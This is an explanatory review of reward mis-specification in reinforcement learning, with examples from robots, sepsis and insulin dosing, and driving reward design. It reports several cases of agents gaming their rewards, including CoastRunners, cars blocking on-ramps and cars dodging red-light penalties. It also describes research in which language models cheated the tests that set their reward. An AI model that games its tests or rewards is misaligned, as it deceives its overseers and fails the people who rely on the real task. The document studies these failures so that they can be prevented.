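# Reward mis-specification as a barrier to using reinforcement learning on robots and in healthcare

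## What a reward function is and what it means to get it wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make a series of decisions by pursuing a numerical reward. The program acts, receives a number, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that earned more, whereas in the more familiar kind of machine learning people supply the right answer for every training example. The method has produced very strong players of board and video games, and researchers have applied it to walking robots, driving, and medical decisions such as how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Few of the medical systems have reached clinical use, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes most reported progress as "far from routine intervention". One possible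 reason is the reward itself, because somebody has to choose the numbers and it is easy to choose them badly.

### States, actions and the sum that counts

At each step the program, called an agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick. In an intensive care unit, the state might hold a patient's latest vital signs and blood tests, and the actions might be doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The reward function produces a number after each action. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a very simple medical reward function that gives +100 at the end if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and 0 at every earlier step.

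Training does not try to make each of these numbers large. It tries to make their total over a run large, and that total is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts. A reward of 100 ten steps away adds about 35 to the return if γ is 0.9 and about 90 if γ is 0.99. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many possible runs.

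A designer therefore cannot judge a reward function by looking at each reward separately. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for every step it spends on the pavement and 50 points for delivering a parcel 50 steps away, which ends the run. With γ at 0.99, delivering the parcel gives a return of about 70 (roughly 40 from the pavement and 30 from the parcel, after discounting), while walking up and down the pavement for ever gives 100. The best policy is therefore never to deliver the parcel, even though each reward seems sensible on its own.

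### What people want and what they reward

The true objective is what the people concerned want from the task, whether or not anyone has written it down. Designers nearly always write down a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective, as steps on the pavement stood in for careful delivery.

A proxy reward can be incomplete and still work. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner. But if the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

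Reward mis-specification is a reversal of this kind: the reward function ranks some behaviour above behaviour that is better by the true objective. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies such that the first has the higher expected return under the proxy and the second has the higher expected return under the true reward. It makes sense to define the fault by ranking because the numbers mean nothing alone. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express. If every reward in the delivery example were doubled, the robot would still stay on the pavement. The definition leaves out how much damage a reversal does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy will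 be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the true objective. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Mis-specification is a fault in the reward function itself, and it can go unnoticed while the learner is too weak to find the behaviour that exposes it. The primer *AI Safety 101* adds that a bug can lead to hacking even when the designer had the right reward in mind. This can happen because the agent is trained on the reward as coded.

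The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way up the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Hitting targets is a good thing to do in that game, but the agent could get a high total without finishing the race.

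### Whether a reward can express any goal

In theory, CoastRunners was easy to fix by rewarding the agent for finishing. Researchers have argued since 2004 over whether such a fix always exists. That year Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Sutton and Barto make a weaker claim in their slides in *Reinforcement Learning*. On whether one number is an adequate notion of a goal, they write, "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

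In one sense the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that if the goal is a particular policy, a reward of +1 for the actions that policy takes and −1 for all others expresses it. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves little need for learning.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied richer tasks, such as a set of acceptable policies that should all be optimal while every other policy is worse. They proved that for some of these tasks, no reward function over states and actions works. One example has only two states and two actions. The agent must use a different action in each state, and either arrangement is acceptable. If both arrangements are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Using the same action in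 both states is therefore optimal too, which the task forbids. The reward cannot rule this out because it depends only on the current state and action, which do not record what the agent does in the other state.

Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments and, in nearly every condition they tried, found some sets that no reward could express. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so it may be impossible to write one reward for every warehouse or hospital ward.

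How far this undermines the hypothesis depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, as they interpret it, holds if and only if preferences over outcomes obey five axioms. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. The fifth limits how much the strength of a preference between two possible histories may change when the same step is added to the start of both. The two-state task breaks the fifth axiom, but adding the missing information to the state avoids the problem.

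Some other goals are harder to express as a reward, and several of them resemble medical goals. The axiom of completeness requires that any two outcomes be comparable, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that this holds for everything people value. Goals of the form "do as much good as possible while keeping expected harm under a limit" can violate two more axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that bodily needs with lethal limits act as minimum conditions to satisfy, and that no single number to maximise can represent them. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that some multi-objective and risk-averse tasks have no suitable scalar reward. They therefore reject the hypothesis, whereas Bowling and colleagues treat goals that violate the axioms as outside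 its scope.

That last dispute is mostly about words. For a designer, the important point is that a single reward function puts everything on one scale, where enough of one thing can make up for another. Zhao warns against encoding absolute clinical prohibitions only as large penalties, because optimisation can trade them away for reward elsewhere. Still, none of these limits explains the boat in the lagoon, because a reward that expressed the goal of the race was possible and nobody had written it.

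### When the reward is not to blame

Riachi and colleagues stress that what an agent learns depends jointly on its training experience, the representation and dynamics of its environment, the learning algorithm and the reward function. Bad behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that the reward is wrong, because problems with the other three can produce behaviour that looks much the same.

Sometimes the learner fails to find a good policy. Skalse and colleagues describe the results of current methods as often highly random and worse than the best available. Poor optimisation shows up as a low return under the reward function as written, whereas an agent that hacks its reward gets a high return.

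The learner can also have a false picture of the world. In offline reinforcement learning, which uses past records without trying anything new, Riachi and colleagues report that algorithms tend to overestimate the return from actions the records do not contain. Hospital records can also make the strongest treatments look harmful, because the sickest patients get them. Simulators can mislead too. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent in Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. In such cases, the return looks high in the data or the simulator but would be lower in the real world, even if the reward function were flawless.

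An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which always stood at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. During training, going right had always led to the coin, so an agent that learned to go right earned the same reward as one that learned to get the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar agent that was rewarded for visiting spheres in the right order but learned to follow its partner instead. A wrong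 reward and a wrongly learned goal can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, and either is enough to leave an agent pursuing something nobody intended.

### From games to robots and patients

Telling these causes apart requires running the policy in the setting where it will be used and examining both the return and the behaviour. This is easy in a video game, which also has a built-in score, although the score in CoastRunners was a poor measure of performance in the race.

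Kitchens and hospital wards do not supply a reward, so a designer has to define one. Riachi and colleagues point out that a two-legged robot rewarded only for moving forward may learn to crawl instead of walk, because crawling is more stable. Specialists seem to make such mistakes too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple checks to reward functions from published driving research and found near-universal flaws.

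The usual way to fix a bad reward in a game is to train, watch, correct and train again. On a physical system, every round uses resources, and some rounds can injure people. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists safety constraints, scarce samples and rewards that are "unspecified, multi-objective, or risk-sensitive" among the obstacles. These compound each other, because a designer who can run only a few trials has few chances to notice a bad reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) raise the same concern about methods that learn a reward from human judgements, since these methods repeatedly run new policies to collect behaviour for people to judge. Their method avoids such runs, and they tested it on insulin dosing, highway driving and pandemic lockdown rules. According to Zhao, most work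 in medicine is offline for this reason. A fault that a games researcher would see within minutes may then stay hidden until a policy reaches patients.

Important effects also go unmeasured. An entry in a hospital record may show that a doctor ordered a drug without showing that the patient received it. The survival reward of plus or minus 100 does not depend on how long the patient stayed, what the treatment cost or how well a survivor recovered. Giving the agent more decisions to make can worsen the problem. Riachi and colleagues imagine an agent that also decides which tests to order and loses reward when results are bad. It might stop suggesting regular blood tests, which would avoid the penalty for results showing that an infection was getting worse.

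A reward function also depends on whose objective it represents. Bowling and colleagues use the example of a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The passenger, the operator and a pedestrian might weight these differently. In hospitals the conflicts are sharper. A reward for short stays can favour sending patients home too early, and an appointment for one person can mean a delay for another. Zhao asks that studies record who chose the objective, whose outcomes count, and which safety rules must always hold.

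## Why a small error in the reward can lead to harmful behaviour

The delivery robot in the previous section never delivers its parcel because it earns 1 point for every step on the pavement. The best policy changes abruptly when the reward per step passes 0.5 points. At 0.49 points, the robot gets the highest return by delivering the parcel, but at 0.51 it gets the highest return by walking up and down for ever. An error of 0.02 points can therefore stop the robot from delivering any parcels. Training favours the policy with the highest return, even when another policy's return is almost as high, and the two policies may produce quite different behaviour.

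*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small error in the reward can lead to harmful behaviour when the reward treats a means as an end. In its main example, an agent receives a large reward for reaching its goal but then spends a very long time away from the goal. If the proxy reward also gives the agent a twentieth of that amount for each step at an intermediate stage, the agent earns more by staying at that stage permanently.

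Such examples show that a small error in the reward can ruin behaviour, but not that it usually does. One reason to expect trouble is that designers leave things out of the reward, which amounts to treating them as if they didn't matter. An agent that maximises the reward will give up those things whenever doing so earns more reward, and the better it is at maximising, the more it will give up.

### What designers leave out

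*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. Economists have long accepted that contracts leave gaps, because people make mistakes, cannot enforce every term and cannot easily think of every case. The paper urges researchers to see a mis-specified reward in the same way, as "fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering". Human workers fill many of the gaps because they know which actions their community regards as wrong. A nurse whose manager asks for shorter hospital stays, for example, knows not to send a bleeding patient home, but a reinforcement learning agent has only the reward to guide it.

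In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident. Choosing the right size for a penalty is also a problem, for example with crashes in driving. They argue that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment may implicitly give no weight to the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. They expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

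The indifference step is almost true by definition for the reward function, since a quantity left out of the sum cannot change it. It is a weaker claim about behaviour, because an agent may protect something its designer forgot if losing it would also lose reward. For example, a robot that falls over with the vase does not move the box, and a patient who dies of a side effect brings no reward for survival. The danger lies in things the agent can sacrifice without losing reward, such as the kidney function of a patient who survives.

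### When the omission starts to cost something

The third step needs a conflict between what the reward covers and what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when such a conflict does harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps increasing the reward for as long as it can.

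Suppose a hospital robot carries supplies through a ward, and the staff value its speed and its care equally, so the true objective is speed plus care. The reward, however, counts only speed. A faster robot has less time to avoid people, so assume that the most care it can take at speed s is 10 − s²/10.

| Speed (the reward) | Care | Speed plus care (the true objective) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
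| 2 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

Going faster reduces care only slightly at first. Around speed 2, another unit of speed reduces care by about 0.4 units. At speed 5 the reduction is 1 unit, and from there on every increase in speed does more harm than good. At speed 20 the reduction is 4 units. The reward keeps rising down the table, so a person who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

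Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this is the general pattern under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when benefits shrink or drawbacks grow. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the reward can fall far enough. If both hold, an agent optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute will eventually push the true objective below any given level, whatever optimisation method it uses. They illustrated this with a content recommendation system that has four attributes, only two of which are included in the reward. Whichever two they picked, the true value ended up lower than it began.

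Physical limits affect the second condition. If the hospital robot were so light and soft that care could not fall below 0, it would stop at speed 10 with a total of 10, no worse than where it started. For many robots, this is a good answer to the whole argument. But a robot too weak to injure a patient is also too weak to lift one. Medical systems are similarly limited by their short lists of actions. Riachi and colleagues note that researchers have confined agents to particular parts of treatment, such as fluids and vasopressors for sepsis or weaning a patient from a ventilator. However, even one action can do great harm if it sets the dose of a drug.

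Another reply is to stop early. In the table, the right moment to stop is at speed 5, but the reward doesn't indicate this. Someone has to measure the true objective from time to time, and if that were easy, the designer could have rewarded it directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that without further assumptions, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the agent off at once, which gains nothing. They obtained a better result by assuming that the agent reduces an omitted attribute only to gain more of a rewarded one. Small steps are then safe if the reward covers whatever the person cares about most at that moment, and if the person revises the reward as priorities change. This requires somebody who can see every attribute and react faster than the agent changes the world. On a hospital ward, that person would have to revise the reward repeatedly while patients are being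 treated.

They also considered an agent that leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. But it is hard to specify "leave everything else alone" for a large and partly unknown set of things. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent with a simple penalty for change would also resist changes made by nature or by other people. Comparing the agent's effects with those of doing nothing is better, but doing nothing can be dangerous too, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. The requirement is even harder to meet in medicine, since few drugs affect only one thing.

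### Whether a safe proxy exists

A designer might hope for a proxy that leaves things out but is still safe however hard the agent optimises it. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is unhackable, meaning that no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a household robot was safe with a reward that counted the attic and bedroom but omitted the kitchen.

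That example depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner. Another policy cleans only the attic, which earns 1 and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks it higher even though it is worse for the owner.

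Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens. Among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof relies on the fact that the expected return is a weighted sum,

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Each policy is thus a point in a space whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward function slopes across the space in one fixed direction. If two reward functions slope in different directions, some movement goes up on one and down on the other. Random policies fill the space without gaps, so two of them always lie along that movement. Limiting the agent to policies that score nearly as well as possible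 on the proxy does not help, because those policies also fill a region without gaps.

The result changes for a finite list of policies, such as a fixed set of treatment protocols. There is then nearly always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found one exception, in which the counts for all the policies lie on a single line.) However, the proof constructs this proxy from the true reward, which the designer usually does not have. Guessing a proxy is risky, as another version of the cleaning example shows. If the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe. If the third is worth 3, the same reward wrongly ranks cleaning the first two above cleaning the third alone.

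*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory to simulators, where most robots that use reinforcement learning train. Even with a perfect reward, an inaccurate simulator will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order if the set of policies is large. If the set is finite, there is still no general guarantee that a useful but imperfect simulator avoids such reversals. However, the paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before reversals above a chosen size become possible.

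These theorems establish less than they may seem to, because a proxy counts as hackable even if it only slightly misranks two policies that no training run would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It gives the same weight to a good policy with a low proxy reward as to a bad policy with a high one, although training pushes the agent only towards the bad one. They remark that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, which would not be a fault in its reward.

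### Goodhart's law and the limits of correlation

In practice, designers use a looser standard and choose a measure that usually goes with the result they want. Under Goodhart's law, such a measure can become unreliable once it is rewarded. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, so bleach use seems a reasonable measure of success. But if bleach use earns reward, the robot can pour bleach down the drain, because the correlation between bleach use and cleaning held only when the bleach went on floors.

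*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse by the true reward than the base policy did. One example uses a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among human drivers. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Agents trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so their behaviour gave no evidence of how average speed would relate to journey time if they did.

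The definition leads to a remedy, which is to reward the agent for the proxy but penalise it for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

(true gain) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain) / σ′ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the agent's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. If the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation and the correlation is 0.8, the formula guarantees that the true reward improves as long as χ² is below about 2.8. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 1.1. The guarantee applies only to policies that stay within situations and actions that sometimes occur under the base policy, so it does not cover a treatment that no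 doctor has tried.

### What happens as agents become more capable

The evidence for the fourth step comes mostly from experiments. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari video game. They wrote true rewards and nine faulty proxies for these tasks. Some proxies gave part of the true reward the wrong weight, some substituted a related quantity, and some measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. They then made the agents more capable through larger neural networks, longer training, finer control over actions and less noisy observations.

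With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell sharply once the agent passed a threshold of capability, so a trial with a weaker agent could give false reassurance about a stronger one. The other four proxies did not show this pattern, although all nine were deliberately mis-specified. A flawed proxy can therefore be good enough, but a designer who relies on one has to know whether its flaw will lower the true reward as agents become more capable.

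Later work suggests that a sharp fall can have warning signs. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models to write code in settings where they could cheat the tests that determined their reward. Before the models cheated regularly, they became better at judging whether code was correct, predicting whether the tests would accept it, and reasoning about the difference. A score based on these abilities forecast when cheating would take hold and how severe it would be, while visible cheating was still rare. Part of the method involves reading the model's written reasoning, so that part could not be used on a small network that outputs insulin doses and produces no written reasoning.

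Of the four tasks in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the insulin task is the closest to medical practice. The agent controls the insulin of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. It earned the proxy reward by keeping down glycaemic risk, a measure of how dangerous the patient's blood sugar is. The true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency room visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger agents reduced the risk but gave more insulin, and the total cost rose with no sharp threshold. The extra insulin must therefore have cost more than the visits it prevented, even though one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units.

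This is a strange example of harm because the more capable agents kept the patient safer at a higher financial cost, which many patients would call an improvement. It counts as a failure only because the researchers treated cost as the true objective, and their summary of the tasks words that objective differently from their main text. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also used the reversed version. Citing the 2022 experiment as a case of an agent endangering diabetics to save money therefore gets its result backwards.

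The reversed task supports the worry about harm much more strongly. The table gives median true rewards from Laidlaw and colleagues, with traffic and insulin figures in thousands. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with actions kept close to the base policy | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
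| Proxy, with situations kept close as well | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the insulin task, training on the proxy reward alone was disastrous, and limiting the agent to choosing a dose did not protect the patient.

Keeping each action close to the base policy prevented the disaster but gained nothing for the patient, because small differences accumulate. If an agent gives slightly less insulin than usual at every step, blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range, even though a doctor who reviewed the doses one at a time might approve them all. Penalising unusual blood sugar levels as well as unusual doses achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward gave.

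Staying close to existing behaviour also limits how much a policy can improve, though. In the pandemic column, the best version of the method achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement, presumably because much better policies look quite unlike the base policy. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each case, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose it so precisely.

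Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill argue that even after a large failure, correcting the reward for only a few transitions (steps from one state to the next) may be enough to restore the best behaviour. Their method has people judge whether the faulty agent or a reference policy behaves better, and mainly lowers rewards that turn out to be too high. On the tasks from 2022, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than methods that learn a whole reward from scratch. But someone still has to run the faulty policy to collect these comparisons, a drawback it shares with other methods based on human judgements.

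## Choosing outcomes and setting their weights, with driving as the example

Most of the failures in the previous section began when a designer left out an outcome or gave it the wrong weight. To avoid them, a designer has to list every outcome that matters, and to whom, and then combine these outcomes into one number. Driving is a good task for studying how people do this, because most adults can tell good driving from bad and researchers have published many papers with reward functions for it. Knox and colleagues, whose eight checks came up earlier, reviewed 19 of these papers and studied ten in depth. They had to write to the researchers for details because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

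### What matters on a drive, and to whom

Their list of outcomes has eight entries: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last entry includes pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, road maintenance, pollution and the climate. By their count, which they call highly subjective, all ten rewards lacked at least one entry. The rewards most often included time, collisions and progress. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar gaps in a partly different set of driving papers. Nine publications left out comfort, and the rewards consistently omitted fuel efficiency and cost.

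A policy can still drive well in some respects when its reward omits an outcome. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by letting copies of it drive all the moving cars in a simulator. The reward penalised collisions and running red lights but did not cover giving way at stop lines or to pedestrians. The policy still learned some courtesy. In 63 test scenes, two cars would have collided at a junction if both had kept their speed, but no cars collided. However, in 59 percent of these scenes, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, contrary to the rule. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene.

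The results with pedestrians were similar. The car stopped in 39 percent of scenes where someone was waiting at a crossing. It gave way in 85 percent of scenes where the person was already walking across, usually by passing behind them, and drove across in front of them in the rest. The cars had learned from the collision penalty to avoid hitting things, which only partly overlaps with obeying traffic law.

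Knox and colleagues say that manufacturers, regulators, research funders, cyclists and nearby residents have a stake in the weights, as do passengers, operators and pedestrians. They note that the right balance may change between regions, or even for the same car in different settings. They suggest either writing many reward functions or giving the policy information about whose interests apply.

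Recent work does something close to the second. Sisask and colleagues drew random weights for each simulated car and gave them to the policy as inputs, so that one policy learned many styles of driving. The weights had the expected effect, with 49 percent of collisions involving a car whose collision weight was in the lowest tenth of the range. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains one policy on many weightings, then fixes the weights at a single "careful-driver" setting when the policy is in use. The designer can therefore choose the weights after training, but someone still has to decide what weights a careful driver should have.

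If two people propose different rewards, there is no agreed way to tell which is better. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward serves the people it affects. In their experience, designers usually train a policy on each candidate and judge its driving by eye. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has since proposed a metric that compares how a person and a reward function rank the same runs. The metric requires a person's ranking as input, so it does not settle whose ranking should count.

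### Outcomes that are hard to measure

Even progress is difficult to write as a formula. An obvious measure is the fraction of the route covered. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both cover half the route on average, but the researchers would much rather use the second for their own commutes. How much a passenger loses by getting out early depends on information the car is unlikely to have, such as whether they are going to the chemist for urgent medicine or a snack. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that simpler measures, such as speed or distance, also reward a car for driving away from its destination.

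Obeying the law is even harder to include in a reward function. A driver who breaks the law can lose money or spend time in court or prison, and these consequences have no obvious common unit. Some violations are also difficult to detect automatically. For example, Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car gave way at a stop line.

The designers included running a red light as an outcome and gave it a weight, but they measured it in the wrong place, which left a loophole. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the reward penalised crossing that line. The policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through on red without a penalty. The designers tested the policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and inspected 110 red-light violations. About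 16 percent involved this manoeuvre. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

Passenger comfort has no usable standard. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, the main industry standard measures vibration reaching the spine and depends on the passenger's age and height, which makes it impractical for a car whose passengers change. Designers therefore penalise things like strong acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or sharp steering. Two of the papers in the review penalised hard braking, which could discourage an emergency stop.

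These formulas also miss part of the passenger's experience. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes safely but later than the passenger would like, leaving the passenger afraid for a moment that the driver has not seen the danger. Surveys could detect this fear, but people's reports are biased, and a survey after every trip would be a nuisance. Whether passengers use the service again might be better evidence, but it is only available long after the braking.

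Collisions differ enormously in severity, but Abouelazm and colleagues found that many rewards penalize them all equally, so a scrape at low speed counts the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers instead base the penalty on the amount of damage, which a simulator can provide but a real car could hardly calculate. The penalty can also grow with the square of the car's speed, but this still ignores whether the car hit a person or a post.

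A designer can also count the same outcome twice, as when a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both include damage to the car. Dropping the collision penalty would leave out injured people, and dropping the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repair costs, and then removing the repair costs because the repair penalty already includes them. They treat double counting only as a warning sign, since it may be harmless or even intended. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), for instance, reduces the reward when a collision is only seconds away and then subtracts another penalty when the danger is nearly critical.

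### Turning the list into one number

Most designers add the reward terms together. Abouelazm and colleagues object that an unweighted sum sets no priorities between safety, progress and comfort. Weights can set these priorities, but their review found no intuitive guidelines for choosing them, and the best weights may differ between driving tasks such as merging and parking. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error, which a later section examines.

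Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the United States Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $10 to the passenger and the only other outcome is a crash that kills one person. One death then cancels the value of 1.16 million trips, or 11.6 million km of driving. People may dispute the $11.6 million, but they can see where it came from, which isn't true of most hand-tuned weights. Comfort and lawfulness would also need prices, which are harder to find.

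Adding terms together also lets a car earn part of the reward while failing at the task. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained the driving agent Roach, whose reward adds terms for speed, position and direction. When they quadrupled the data in each training update, the agent stayed still on many routes, and its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. A motionless car still earns the position and direction rewards if it is in the right place and facing the right way.

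Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a product. At each step, the agent earns the percentage of the route it has just completed, so a motionless car earns nothing. This percentage is multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding, and a serious fault such as a collision ends the run. Agents trained with this reward scored 38 with the larger updates but only 21 with the smaller ones, so its advantage depended on the size of the updates. *Beyond Policy Support* uses a similar product but stops most factors from falling below 0.1, so that poor driving reduces the reward for progress without cancelling it.

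A designer can also avoid weights by putting the objectives in strict order, so that comfort, for example, is considered only after safety. A strict order alone would keep the car parked, since any movement adds some risk. So each objective needs a threshold for what is good enough, and Abouelazm and colleagues note that people have to tune these thresholds by hand. They prefer "rulebooks", which rank traffic rules by importance so that a planner can break a minor rule to keep a major one. Rulebooks have worked in autonomous cars' planning software, but the review leaves their use in reward functions to future work.

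Some evidence suggests that the exact weights matter less than which outcomes are included. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tried different weights in a driving planner and found only minor effects on a benchmark of difficult scenes, whereas removing a whole term noticeably lowered performance. This is reassuring about the balance between progress and comfort, but less so about the weight on collisions. That weight has to account for differences as large as that between a crash every 10,000 km and one every million, which a benchmark of short scenes can hardly detect.

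### Whether a crash ranks above staying parked

People find it hard to score a drive, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues use this in a simple check of a reward function. The designer picks two runs that everyone would rank the same way, calculates the return of each, and checks whether the better run has the higher return. In their main test, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. They assume that anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer a parked car to a certain crash.

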